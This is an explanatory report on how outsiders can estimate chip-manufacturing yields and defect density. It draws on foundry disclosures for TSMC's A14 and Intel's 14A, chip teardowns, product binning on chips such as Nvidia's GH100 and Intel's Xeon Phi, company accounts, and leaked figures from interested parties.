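TSMC has begun to disclose yield figures for A14, the node after N2. In April 2025 it said only that A14's yield was "ahead of schedule". In July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that an "internal product-like vehicle" had reached close to 90% device performance and close to 90% yield on the 256 Mb SRAM. The performance figure compares transistor speed with its target, so it is not a parametric yield. If the July yield and the "over 80%" from April 2026 describe the same kind of wafers, the expected number of fatal faults roughly halved in three months.

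N2 passed 80% in its better batches about 15 months before the half-year in which TSMC planned to start production, and A14 passed 80% about 27 months before its own. Shilov attributes the faster progress to what TSMC learned about nanosheets on N2, which is a reasonable explanation. A14 is ahead even if its 80% was a best-batch figure like N2's, and further ahead if it was an average. However, the comparison depends on the planned production dates. TSMC says a node now takes five to seven years from development to full production, and a more generous timetable would also make the yields look early.

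### Intel's 14A

Intel has been less specific about 14A. TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026) reports that Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, told a Bank of America conference in June 2026 that 14A's performance and yield were ahead, presumably of 18A's, at the same stage of maturity. He made his statement on defect density at a Deutsche Bank conference in August, about two years before Intel plans high-volume production. Tom's Hardware quotes him as comparing 14A with Intel's target curve, its previous nodes and its 22 nm process.

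Intel has not published the target, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ambitious. The other two comparisons are not quite consistent. Zinsner said that defects were falling faster than on any previous node, then said that Intel had not seen such performance "since 22nm", which suggests that 22 nm did about as well. The nodes in between also set a low standard. 高, in *英特尔14A传来重大进展*, lists a 14 nm process delayed a year by poor yield, a failed first version of 10 nm, the cancelled 20A, and 18A, which still had a high defect density when volume production began. 高 nevertheless finds the 14A result striking, because 14A uses newer lithography machines and a more complicated structure than 22 nm.

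The eventual yield depends heavily on the unstated starting defect density. Suppose 14A's defect density halves every six months until mass production two years later, a sixteenfold fall. If it started at 8 per cm², it would reach 0.5, and a 100 mm² die would yield 61%. If it started at 2, it would reach 0.125, and the same die would yield 88%. Zinsner's statement is consistent with both cases and many others. It is decent evidence that 14A was not in trouble in August 2026, but nobody can compare it with TSMC's figures for A14.

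### How far to believe the figures

The foundry chooses what to measure. SRAM packs transistors more tightly than most other circuits, so it is a demanding test for random defects in the lowest layers of a chip. It is a weaker test of the upper layers of wiring, and it repeats a layout that engineers have spent years refining. A processor contains many different layouts, any of which may fail systematically. Shilov says of A14 that a high SRAM yield shows few defects and a uniform process in a highly repetitive structure, but that a commercial processor may have lower functional and parametric yields. The N2 abstract also mentions a logic test chip with more than 3 billion gates, but its "~>90%" figure is for the SRAM.

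Using a 256 Mb memory at every node makes each new node look slightly better, because the memory shrinks. It took up about 8.0 mm² on N5 and 6.7 mm² on N2. A yield of 80% on the memory alone allows 2.8 defects per cm² on N5 and 3.3 on N2, so the yield can stay the same even if defect density is 19% higher.

Repair could make a larger difference. The 5 nm test chip had no self-repair circuits, and Yeap stated that N2's peak yield was without repair, so both figures are more useful than most. Wei did not say whether the 90% for A14 was before or after repair. If it was after, and repair multiplied the number of good dies by 1.4, as in the earlier example, the yield before repair was 64% and the defect density was four times the value calculated from 90%.

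When a foundry compares a new node with its own earlier one, customers can learn whether the new node is on schedule, but little about how it compares with a rival's. The earlier node may also have been poor. TSMC uses N3 as a benchmark for N2, and Brett Simpson of Arete Research put Apple's yield on N3 at 55% in 2023. Companies can also choose when to make the comparison. 高 observes that Intel published almost nothing about progress on Intel 4 and Intel 3. Silence is not reliable evidence of bad yields, though. TSMC gave no die yield for N2 in 2026 while it was planning to expand 2 nm capacity by 70% a year.

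Securities law offers some protection against invented figures. TSMC and Intel both have shares listed in the United States, where the law forbids false statements and misleading half-truths about facts that matter to investors. It also protects companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that come with adequate warnings. TSMC opened its July call with the usual warning that forward-looking statements carry significant risks, and Wei's date of 2028 for A14 production is a forecast of this kind. His "close to 90%" describes something that had already happened, so the rule for forecasts does not cover it. Making up such a number would be reckless, so it almost certainly describes real wafers.

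The law does much less to ensure that those wafers were typical. Investors who sue over a yield figure must show that it was false or misleading, which is difficult if the company never stated the die area, the test or the sample. Courts often treat phrases like "excellent progress" as too vague to mislead anyone. The legal risk discourages outright lies, but it also gives companies a reason to leave out the details outsiders need to calculate a defect density.

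## What can be learned from the chip and its product range?

Anyone can buy a finished chip and measure it. This gives the area of a real product and the number of spare parts built into it, both of which foundries often leave out of their conference papers. The company's product range also gives some idea of what it does with partly faulty dies.

### Taking a chip apart

The teardown of the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, is a good example. The chip's manufacturer, the Chinese foundry SMIC, had published no roadmap that named the process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* says observers wondered whether it was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved version of SMIC's existing N+2.

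Analysts begin with the closed package. Its markings may show who assembled it and when, and X-rays show how many dies it contains. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, dated one of the phones' memory packages to week 45 of 2025 and worked out the size of the memory dies from an X-ray scan. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on the security risks of reverse engineering, describes the next step, in which the laboratory removes the package chemically or mechanically. This exposes the die for photography.

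The die's area is its length times its width, both measured from a photograph of known scale. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin's area at about 140 mm². The main source of error is the thin strip of scrap silicon that the saw leaves around the circuit. On a 10 by 14 mm die, a 0.05 mm strip on each side adds 1.7% to the area, which hardly matters for a yield estimate.

To identify the node, the laboratory cuts through the die and examines the exposed edge with an electron microscope. The most useful measurements are pitches, the distances from one repeated feature to the next. On the Kirin, Ahmad and Wagner measured a transistor gate pitch of 57 nm, 9.5% smaller than on N+2. The wire pitch in the lowest metal layer was 32.5 nm, 19% smaller than on N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had already concluded from its own measurements that the chip used a newer process, N+3, which was still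 well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

A single dimension can give a false impression of how advanced a process is. The Kirin's lowest wires are closer together than the 36 nm that Intel uses on Panther Lake, which is made on the much more advanced 18A process. Measurements also contain errors. Ahmad and Wagner cut open a TSMC 6 nm chip for comparison and measured a wire pitch of about 43 nm where they expected about 40 nm.

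The last step is to count the repeated units. Some are visible in the first photograph, but for others the laboratory has to strip the die layer by layer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on chip reverse engineering, divides the recovery of a circuit into five stages, from preparing the sample to extracting the list of connections, but a yield estimate doesn't need the later ones. Ahmad and Wagner counted four mid-sized processor cores on the Kirin, six graphics units, and a shared cache of four banks with 24 memory arrays each. If a die has more units than any product made from it uses, the extra ones are spares. Spare rows inside a memory array are much harder to find this way.

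### The missing defect density

A teardown establishes the area, the node and most of the redundancy. It can't show how many dies failed, because the failed dies never left the factory or its contractors. TechInsights' yield calculator requires the user to enter the defect density. For a 140 mm² die, the Poisson formula gives a yield of 87% at 0.1 defects per cm², 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1.0, and a photograph of a working die doesn't show which of these is more likely.

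Analysts can still judge how difficult a process must be. SMIC has no access to the newest lithography machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes, and each pass adds a chance of misalignment. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 for this reason. His engineering argument is sound, but it is equally consistent with yields of 30% and 60%.

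Finding a chip on sale proves that its process has produced something sellable. Teardowns confirmed this for a cryptocurrency-mining chip made on Samsung's 3 nm process and for Intel's first 10 nm laptop chip. But even a process that yields 5% can produce chips for sale if the buyer or the manufacturer will bear the cost.

### The ratio of faulty to perfect dies

The product range can sometimes supply the missing density. Suppose a die has several identical cores, and the company sells perfect dies as one model and dies with one faulty core as a cheaper one. The rest of the die has to work in both models, so its yield cancels out when an analyst divides one quantity by the other. Under the Poisson model, for n cores of area a each, the ratio of one-fault dies to perfect dies is:

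R = n × (exp(a × D0) − 1)

When defects are rare on any single core, this ratio is very nearly the total core area times D0. If there are 10 one-fault dies for every 100 perfect ones, and the cores cover 50 mm² (0.5 cm²), then D0 is about 0.1/0.5, or 0.2 per cm². The exact formula with eight cores gives 0.199.

From there the analyst can estimate the yield of the whole die. If the die measures 100 mm², 82% of dies should be perfect and another 8% should have one bad core, for a sellable yield of 90%. Clustering makes a modest difference, as the same ratio on the same die implies a D0 of 0.22 with α = 2.

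The calculation needs sales figures for each model, which companies seldom publish. It also assumes that every cheap chip has a faulty core and that every die with one faulty core is sold. Companies have good commercial reasons to break both assumptions. The table shows what an outsider would calculate in different cases, all starting from the same wafers, with 100 perfect dies and 10 with one faulty core.

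| What the company does | Full model sold | Cheaper model sold | D0 an outsider would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells every die as what it is | 100 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Also sells 20 perfect dies as the cheaper model | 80 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Scraps or stockpiles half of the one-fault dies | 100 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Does both | 80 | 25 | 0.63 |

Selling good dies cheaply causes the larger error here, and it is common once a process matures. AMD's dual-core Phenom II X2 was a 258 mm² quad-core die with two cores switched off. *Unlocking the Phenom II X2 555* (Shimpi, 2010) explains that AMD introduced it to use up faulty dies, but the model created its own demand, and as yields improved AMD had to meet that demand with fully working dies. By changing a motherboard setting, Shimpi restored both disabled cores on his $99 sample, which then matched a quad-core model costing about $160.

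One sample proves little, but the motherboard maker ASRock also tried to unlock a number of Phenom II chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II*, which concentrated on the triple-core version, the chips divided fairly evenly into those that ran stably with the extra parts on, those that ran unstably and those that would not unlock. Suppose AMD had sold 30 cut-down chips for every 100 full ones, and a third of the 30 were actually defect-free. The true ratio would be 20 to 110, or 0.18, and an outsider using 0.30 would overstate defect density by 65%. The unstable chips complicate the estimate further, because some of their cores may have worked but missed the speed or power limits, and D0 normally excludes such failures.

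### Nvidia's H100 and H200

The ratio is even harder to use when a company sells no perfect dies. Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI processors share a die called GH100. According to Nvidia (2022), the full die has an area of 814 mm² and 144 computing units, arranged in 72 pairs. The H200 and the main version of the H100 each have 132 units switched on, while the H100 version for ordinary server slots has 114.

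*Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers disable a chip's faulty units and then switch off working ones until it matches a fixed specification. The number of switched-off pairs is therefore not a count of defects. If it were, the six pairs switched off on the 814 mm² GH100 die would mean 0.74 defects per cm², and the 15 missing from the smaller version would mean 1.84. At 0.15 defects per cm², the density the paper uses as an illustration, the die would have 1.2 defects on average, and most of the six missing pairs would be in working order.

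Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, tried to locate the missing units on 28 H200s. This is difficult because Nvidia renumbers the surviving units to hide the gaps. To work out which of the die's eight groups of nine pairs each surviving unit belonged to, they first ran programs that the hardware must keep within a single group. For the units they couldn't assign this way, they measured which group's connection to the cache each one was competing for.

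On 23 of the 28 chips (82%), six of the groups had lost one pair each and the other two were intact. If all six missing pairs were faulty and the faults fell at random, that pattern would appear on only about 10% of chips. So Nvidia evidently chooses many of the pairs it switches off, and prefers to spread them out.

The other five chips allow a rough estimate of the real faults. If Nvidia uses the even pattern whenever it can, departing from it only when some group has two or more faulty pairs, and if faults are independent, then 23 even chips out of 28 imply an average of about two faulty pairs per die, although a sample this small would also fit one or three. But at two independent faults per die, groups with exactly two faulty pairs should be about 14 times as common as groups with more. Only one of the five uneven chips had a group missing two pairs, while three had a group missing three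 and one had a group missing four. Defects on these dies may cluster, one defect may disable several pairs, or Nvidia may follow some other rule, and any of these would make the estimate unreliable.

Nvidia's product range shows that the company planned for faulty units and can sell a GH100 die with six bad pairs at full price. We can't tell from the range whether perfect dies are rare, because dies with 144 and 132 working units become the same product. Nvidia may prefer a large supply of identical chips to a small supply of slightly faster ones.

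### A case where the faults were visible

Intel's Xeon Phi x200, a processor for supercomputers, is a rare exception. Its die has 76 cores in 38 pairs, and Intel sold versions with 64, 68 and 72 cores. The Texas Advanced Computing Center bought 4,200 of the 68-core version, each with four pairs switched off, and software could identify which four. In *Disabled Core Patterns and Core Defect Rates in Xeon Phi x200*, McCalpin found more than 1,100 different patterns, about three-quarters of which occurred only once. The most common pattern, found on over 30% of the machines, had the four pairs directly above and below the two memory controllers switched off.

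McCalpin inferred that these four were the default spares. Intel switched them off when everything else worked, and switched one back on to replace each faulty pair elsewhere. A missing pair in any other position therefore marked a real defect. *Disabled Core Patterns and Core Defect Rates in Intel Xeon Phi x200* (2021), a shorter account from the University of Texas at Austin, gives an average of 1.38 defects per chip for the 504 processors installed in June 2016 and 1.19 for the 3,696 installed in April 2017. The difference is too large to be chance. After adding an estimate for defects hidden in the spares, McCalpin put the average for the whole machine at 1.36 per chip. Counting the four switched-off pairs as four defects would have given a figure about three times too high.

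The data also fit the assumption of random faults much better than the H200's do. About 1,290 chips, or 31%, had no visible defect, and a Poisson distribution with the observed average of 1.21 predicts 30%. However, all the chips were the 68-core version. Intel may have sent some of its cleaner dies to the 72-core version and some of its worse ones to the 64-core version, so the average for all sellable dies could differ.

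### Dies that outsiders never see

McCalpin himself thought the result had little to do with yield. Every chip in the sample had working memory controllers, working input and output circuits and a complete network between the cores, because Intel sold no version without them. Intel discarded dies that failed in any of those parts. If the parts that had to work covered half as much area as the cores and had the same defect density, they would average 0.68 defects and 51% of dies would survive. If they covered as much area as the cores, 26% would survive, but the 4,200 chips in the sample would look the same in both cases.

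This is survivor bias, and buying more chips does not reduce it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise picture of the dies that passed. The effect is easiest to see on a chip whose makers have also published the failures. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) reports such results for a particle detector's readout chip. Of all the dies tested, 85.88% worked fully and another 4.06% worked apart from minor problems with some input channels. The remaining 10.06% failed basic testing, had too many bad channels or had other defects. If the makers had sold the first two groups, a buyer would have found 95.5% of the chips fully working and seen no sign of the 10.06% that were rejected.

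The ratio calculation is meant to get round this by using the partly faulty dies to estimate the losses among those that nobody sees. Here the ratio is 4.7 partly faulty dies to 100 perfect ones. Under the Poisson model, that ratio gives the true figure of 85.88% only if the input channels make up about 31% of the die's vulnerable area. An outsider who thought they made up half would calculate 91%. The calculation also assumes that random defects cause all the losses, but this chip had a timing fault in its memory blocks, and losses from that fault would not depend on area.

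No published study appears to have tested the method on a commercial processor by comparing its yield estimates with the manufacturer's own figures. McCalpin's study comes closest, but it checks whether the faults look random and doesn't test whether the implied yield is right.

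## What do a company's accounts reveal about its yields?

A teardown can't find failed dies, but they still cost money to make, and that cost ends up in some company's accounts. Most large chipmakers publish accounts every quarter. To estimate a yield from these accounts, an outsider has to work out how wafer costs affect the profit margin, then try to work backwards from the margin.

### From the wafer to the margin

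The first step is the cost of a good die:

cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

If a processed wafer costs $20,000 and holds 500 dies, each good die costs $80 at a yield of 50% and $57 at 70%. The same gain in yield saves more when yields are low. Going from 30% to 50% saves $53 per good die, while going from 70% to 90% saves $13.

The company adds packaging and testing costs to the cost of the die and records the finished chip in inventory at the total. When it sells the chip, that amount moves into cost of sales. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of sales. Ignoring packaging, a chip that sells for $120 earns a gross margin of 33% at a 50% yield and 52% at a 70% yield. At a 30% yield, the die costs $133, so the company loses money on every sale.

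The company must record that loss before it sells the die. Accounting rules cap the value of inventory at what the company expects to receive for it, less the cost of finishing and selling it. The company must therefore write the $133 die down to $120 or less, and the difference goes into cost of sales at once. Under US rules, companies also charge abnormal waste to the current quarter but include normal scrap in the cost of the good dies. Managers have to judge how much scrap is normal on a new process, so two companies with identical yields may report the losses in different quarters.

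Write-downs improve later results. A company that doubts it can sell a batch of early chips may write them down to zero, which accountants call reserving them. If it later sells the chips, the whole price counts as gross profit.

A write-down appears in the accounts in the quarter when managers recognise the problem, but better yields take longer to show up. Intel (2026) reported inventories of $12.5 billion at the end of June 2026 and cost of sales of $9.6 billion for the quarter. At that rate the inventory would last about 118 days, with unfinished chips accounting for 82 of them. Some changes take longer. Intel began shifting its wafer production towards server chips in the third quarter of 2025, and Zinsner, its finance chief, said in January 2026 that those wafers would not leave the factory until late in the first quarter. A yield gain made in spring may therefore not reach the gross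 margin until late summer or autumn.

### Intel's results since late 2025

In October 2025 Zinsner told analysts that 18A yields were adequate for the supply Intel needed but too low for the margins it wanted. He expected yields to be high enough for those margins around the end of 2026. One SemiWiki forum contributor found this discouraging for 18A in the short term. Another was relieved that most of Intel's revenue came from older processes and from chips made by TSMC.

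The results that followed look like steady improvement. Most of the table comes from Tan and Zinsner (2026), *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner*, the title Intel gives the two executives' prepared remarks each quarter. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Blackwood (2026), *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, except for the foundry loss, which comes from Hsiao (2026), *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*.

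| Quarter | Gross margin Intel forecast | Gross margin reported | Foundry revenue | Foundry operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 36.5% | 37.9% | $4.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Q1 2026 | 34.5% | 41.0% | $5.4bn | $2.4bn |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0% | 41.8% | $5.8bn | $2.1bn |
| Q3 2026 | 41.0% (GAAP) | 43.0% (GAAP) | $6.7bn | $1.9bn |
| Q4 2026 | 38.0% (37.1% GAAP) | – | – | – |

GAAP is the standard set of US accounting rules. Non-GAAP margins leave out certain costs, such as pay in shares, and are usually one or two percentage points higher. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Intel reported a margin of 40.0% on its own measure and 38.2% under GAAP.

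The executives' comments on 18A became more confident over the same period. In January Tan said that yields matched Intel's plans but were still below where he wanted them. Tan and Zinsner reported that yields were ahead of internal projections by April, and in July yields were ahead of the targets Intel had set in March.

The foundry's loss fell from 56 cents per dollar of revenue to 28 cents in three quarters. But outside customers paid the foundry just $293 million in the second quarter, 5% of its revenue. The rest came from Intel's own product groups and depends on the prices the foundry charges them. In January Zinsner expected "Intel 18A pricing" to help raise foundry revenue in the following quarter. A higher internal price reduces the foundry's loss and the product groups' profit by the same amount, whatever the yield.

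The foundry's loss can grow even as its yields improve. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers at $20,000 each, gets 250 good dies from each and sells them for $60 apiece. It loses $50 million. If it then processes 30,000 wafers and yield rises to 60%, or 300 good dies per wafer, it loses $60 million, because it sells many more dies at a smaller loss on each. Something like this may have happened in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the foundry's loss widened by $188 million and Zinsner blamed the early ramp of 18A.

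Other spending can hide an improvement in yields. In the first quarter of 2026, better yields on three processes raised the gross margin of Intel's foundry, but its operating loss shrank by only $72 million because Intel spent more on 14A. In the second quarter the loss shrank by $348 million, which Zinsner attributed to higher yields, shorter production times and larger scale.

It is also unclear how Intel divides the cost of bad dies between its foundry and its product groups. Zinsner said in April that the foundry carried most of the cost of ramping up 18A, but he also listed better 18A yields among the reasons for higher profit in the PC chip group, so the product side evidently bears some of the cost. Hsiao said in October that the savings were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds.

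### Working backwards to a yield

The most useful number for an outsider is the cost of a single product. In July 2026 Tan and Zinsner reported that the foundry had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake model by roughly 50% since the start of the year. If the wafer cost had stayed the same and the 18A die were the only cost, the yield would have doubled. It could have gone from 30% to 60% or from 40% to 80%, but it couldn't have started above 50%, because a yield can't exceed 100%.

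Zinsner expected a further 20% reduction by the end of the year. If he meant 20% of the remaining cost, the product would then cost 40% of what it did in January and, by the same reasoning, the starting yield could have been at most 40%. If he meant 20% of the original cost, the limit is 30%.

These caps depend on a constant cost per wafer, which is unlikely when a factory is increasing its output, because much of its cost is fixed. A factory with fixed costs of $300 million a quarter and material costs of $5,000 per wafer would spend $20,000 per wafer at 20,000 wafers a quarter, but $15,000 at 30,000. If its yield stayed at 50%, the cost of a good die would fall from $80 to $60, as much as if yield had risen to 67% at the original output.

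Intel's 18A output rose by more than 50% in the second quarter. If Intel counted good dies rather than wafers, part of that rise may have come from better yields. The next table shows the final yield needed to halve the cost of a die, given different falls in the cost of a wafer.

| Fall in wafer cost | Start at 30% | Start at 40% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 25% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
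| 40% | 36% | 48% | 60% |

Panther Lake also contains other dies, and Intel has to package and test the whole product. If the 18A die made up 60% of the original cost and the other costs stayed the same, the die's cost would have had to fall by 83% to halve the total. At a constant wafer cost, that would require a sixfold rise in yield. Such a rise is hard to believe, so either the other costs fell too or Zinsner was counting only the foundry's share. A sceptic could also point out that Intel chose which model to mention.

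Hsiao's headline gives a smaller reduction, 40%, for 18A as a whole. This doesn't contradict the 50% because that figure was for one product, and the starting dates may also differ. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Tan gave a yield of 70% in November. Combined with the 40% reduction, this implies a starting yield of 42% if wafer costs were constant and 56% if they fell by a quarter. The 70% has to come from outside the accounts, and the calculation doesn't verify it.

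### Other explanations for the same margins

Estimating a yield from the company-wide gross margin is harder, because 18A is only part of Intel's business. Suppose 18A products made up 10% of the $9.6 billion cost of sales in the second quarter of 2026. Raising their yield from 50% to 70% would have saved about $275 million, or 1.7 points of gross margin. The effect of a 10-point increase in yield would be hard to distinguish from the margin's ordinary variation between quarters.

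Higher prices could have had a larger effect. Intel had forecast revenue of $14.3 billion and a margin of 39% for that quarter, which implies costs of $8.7 billion. If those costs had stayed the same and Intel had charged 5% more for everything, the margin would have been 41.9%, close to the 41.8% it reported. Zinsner attributed the gain to better yields, higher revenue, a richer mix of products and price increases, but he didn't say how much each contributed.

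Depreciation spreads the cost of buildings and machines over the years they are in use. Intel's depreciation was $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.9 billion a quarter. If all of it counted as a cost of the chips sold, it would have equaled almost 22% of the first quarter's $13.6 billion in revenue and 18% of the second quarter's $16.1 billion. The higher sales would therefore have raised the margin by more than three percentage points with no change in yield.

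Depreciation also makes it hard to compare companies. TSMC writes off most of its production machines over five years, while Intel has used eight years for many of its own since 2023. A $200 million lithography machine costs $40 million a year on the first schedule and $25 million on the second. An analyst comparing the two companies' margins could mistake this accounting difference for a manufacturing one.

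Reserves had opposite effects within a few months. Intel beat its margin forecast for the first quarter of 2026 by 6.5 points, the largest gap in the table, partly because it sold chips it had previously taken reserves against. If it had sold $200 million of chips already written down to zero, that alone would have added 0.9 points to its margin. Zinsner gave yields a smaller role, saying that better 18A yields had offset some of the extra cost of starting up the new node. In the second quarter the PC chip group took inventory charges, but Zinsner said these came from adjusting the factory network to demand, so they are not evidence of bad wafers.

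The product mix can hide or exaggerate the effect of yield on a company's margin. In late 2025 Intel was using more of its own factory capacity for server chips and buying more PC chips from outside, which lowered its margin. When Zinsner forecast a lower margin for the second quarter of 2026, he gave the larger contribution from 18A as one reason. This is evidence that 18A products were still less profitable than Intel's average that spring, but the gap could come from low yields, expensive new machines or both.

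A company's margin can fall for reasons other than yield, as Intel's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 shows. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reported that Intel expected its GAAP margin to drop from 43% to 37.1%. An explosion had stopped production at its factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, for about two weeks. *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목* (박, 2026) reported that Zinsner told Reuters the stoppage took about two points off the forecast. The factory mainly makes data-centre chips on a 10 nm process, so the accident was unrelated to 18A yields. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reported that Intel also expected its PC chip sales to fall by 20% from the previous quarter.

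A company can also have a good margin despite a yield problem. On the call that followed the 43% result, Tan named the yield and production time of Intel 3, an older process for server chips, as one of the main limits on supply. Demand for those chips was so strong that Intel could earn more on them while wasting a significant number of dies. Nobody could have worked out from the company's gross margin that Intel 3 was the process limiting supply.

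### Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung

Sometimes a company names low yield as the cause of a charge. Nvidia did so in August 2024, when it reported a gross margin of 75.1%, down from 78.4% the previous quarter. It attributed the drop to a larger share of new products and to provisions for low-yielding material for its new Blackwell AI processors. It had also changed Blackwell's mask, the stencil used to print the circuit pattern, to improve yield.

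A 3.3-point drop in margin on Nvidia's revenue of $30 billion is about $1 billion. Even if the provisions caused the whole drop, an outsider could not calculate a yield from that sum. At $20,000 a wafer, $1 billion could be the loss on 50,000 worthless wafers or on 100,000 that kept half their value, and the provisions may also have covered material other than wafers. The charge does show that the problem was expensive and roughly when Nvidia recognised it.

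Nvidia's provision doesn't show who was at fault for the low yields. In October 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a design flaw had caused them and that the blame was entirely Nvidia's. An analyst who had read the provision as a sign of trouble in TSMC's process would have been wrong. The charge appeared in Nvidia's accounts rather than TSMC's, as one would expect when a foundry charges by the wafer.

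TSMC gives investors another clue when it estimates how many points a new node will take off its gross margin, an effect it calls dilution. In January 2024 it expected its 3 nm process to dilute the year's margin by about three to four points. The process brought in 18% of wafer revenue in 2024, so a dilution of 3.5 points implies its margin was roughly 19 points below the average for the rest of the business.

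Low yield could explain some of that gap, but so could depreciation on new machines and the prices TSMC had agreed with its first customers. If those customers paid per wafer, a bad die would not directly cost TSMC anything. TSMC's overall gross margin rose that year from 54.4% to 56.1%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the dilution.

Samsung discloses less than that level of detail would require, reporting the profit of its Device Solutions division, which combines memory chips, chip design and the foundry, but no separate profit or loss for the foundry. The foundry losses reported in the press are therefore estimates. Analysts typically estimate the profit on memory and subtract it from the division's total. Suppose the division earned 20 trillion won and an analyst put memory profit at 22 trillion, leaving a loss of 2 trillion for the other businesses. A 5% error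 in the memory figure would change that loss by 1.1 trillion, more than half of it, and the analyst would still have to separate the foundry from chip design.

Even with a correct estimate of the loss, it would be hard to infer yield. A foundry with few customers loses money on idle machines however well it makes each wafer. Samsung also had a charge unrelated to yield in the second quarter of 2025, when the division's profit fell to 0.4 trillion won. Among the causes, Samsung cited inventory losses linked to US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which could have occurred even if the chips worked perfectly.

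### Direction, timing and severity

Accounts are most useful when several items agree and the company has explained the cause. Intel's falling product cost, shrinking foundry loss and rising 18A output are all consistent with an improving yield in the first half of 2026. Each could have another cause, but all three together are harder to explain if yield was flat or falling. The inventory figures suggest that some of the improvement happened months before the margin reflected it.

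If a company openly blames yield for a charge, as Nvidia did in 2024, or for a profit warning, as AMD did in 2011, that is strong evidence of a serious problem, because managers have good reason to prefer another explanation. The absence of a charge is much weaker evidence that yields are good, because a customer may be bearing the cost, or the product may sell for so much that even expensive dies are profitable.

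To estimate the yield as a percentage, an outsider would need the wafer cost, the number of dies per wafer and the company's target cost per die. The yield implied by Zinsner's remark of October 2025 depends heavily on these figures. Suppose Intel needed a die cost of $60 to reach its target margin and fitted 500 dies on a wafer. A yield too low for that margin would be anything below 50% if the wafer cost $15,000, 67% if it cost $20,000 and 83% if it cost $25,000.

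## Where do leaked yield figures come from?

Most yield percentages in the news come from people who talk to reporters or analysts on condition of anonymity. Some have seen test results and others repeat what they heard, but nearly all have a stake in how the foundry's yield looks. Newspapers, brokers and websites then repeat the figure, often without its qualifications.

### Who talks

| Who | What they can see | Likely slant |
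|---|---|---|
| Foundry staff | Results for their own product or production line | Up, to help sales or their own standing; down, out of grievance |
| Customers | Results for their own dies only | Down, to get a discount or excuse a late product; up, to put pressure on another supplier |
| Suppliers and contractors | Machine orders and wafer deliveries; pass rates, if they do the testing | Up, because a busy foundry is good for their own sales |
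| Rival foundries | Little beyond gossip from shared suppliers and former staff | Down |
| Investors | Whatever they pay others to find out | Whichever way they have bet |

Testing contractors are among the outsiders best placed to know a foundry's yields. In September 2025 the Korean business outlet The Bell reported that outside partners would test the wafers for Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor, while Samsung would do the packaging and later tests itself. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Starts Exynos 2600 Mass Production, Yield Estimated to Reach 50%* (2025) covered the story in English. Staff at those partners would know what share of the dies passed the wafer test, but not how many failed later or what the yields of Samsung's other chips were.

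A customer may want to overstate a foundry's yield to one company and understate it to another. According to TrendForce's *Samsung 2nm Yields Reportedly at ~55%, Below Mass Production Threshold* (2026), Korean reports in April said that Qualcomm had chosen TSMC for its next flagship phone processor but might keep talking to Samsung, partly for leverage on price. A customer in that position would like TSMC to think Samsung's yields are good and Samsung to think its yields are low enough to justify a discount.

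Qualcomm and Samsung were still negotiating in September. *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) listed price, yield and process optimisation as unresolved. Two weeks later, on 28 September, *퀄컴과 길어진 협상…HBM4가 바꾼 삼성전자 파운드리 셈법* (박, 2026) cited an unnamed industry source who said that the obstacle was price and terms, and that Samsung had enough orders to refuse unreasonable demands. The same day, the Korean outlet ChosunBiz reported that Samsung's 2 nm yield was close to 60%. Both the source's account and the timing of the yield report suited Samsung, but there is no evidence that Samsung supplied the figure.

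### Who passes it on

Samsung's yield figures leak mainly through Korean business papers, whose reporters talk regularly to its staff, suppliers and customers. Samsung is one of the country's biggest advertisers, so editors have a reason to be careful with bad news about it, but a crisis there also attracts readers.

Taiwanese outlets are closer to TSMC and its suppliers, and for Samsung's yields they often repeat Korean reports or quote analysts. DIGITIMES's *Samsung 2nm yields reportedly remain below mass production threshold* took its figure from the Korean paper Busan Ilbo. TechNews' *三星重申技術藍圖，分析師：良率仍是關鍵* (2026) cited analysts who called yield Samsung's biggest challenge. Many of these outlets' readers own TSMC shares and have little reason to question bad news about Samsung.

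Brokers put estimates in research notes for their clients. In early 2026 KeyBanc, which has also published estimates for Intel's 18A, put Samsung's 2 nm yield below 40%. Brokers earn commission when clients trade, so they benefit from estimates that contradict the consensus. But analysts sign their notes, and clients can drop an analyst who is often wrong. Sohail, in *Samsung’s 2nm GAA Yield Evaluations From One Investment Firm*, asked Samsung about the KeyBanc figure, and the company replied that it "does not comment on baseless rumors nor speculation". Sohail read this as near-confirmation that KeyBanc was only estimating, but Samsung would presumably have said the same about a correct figure.

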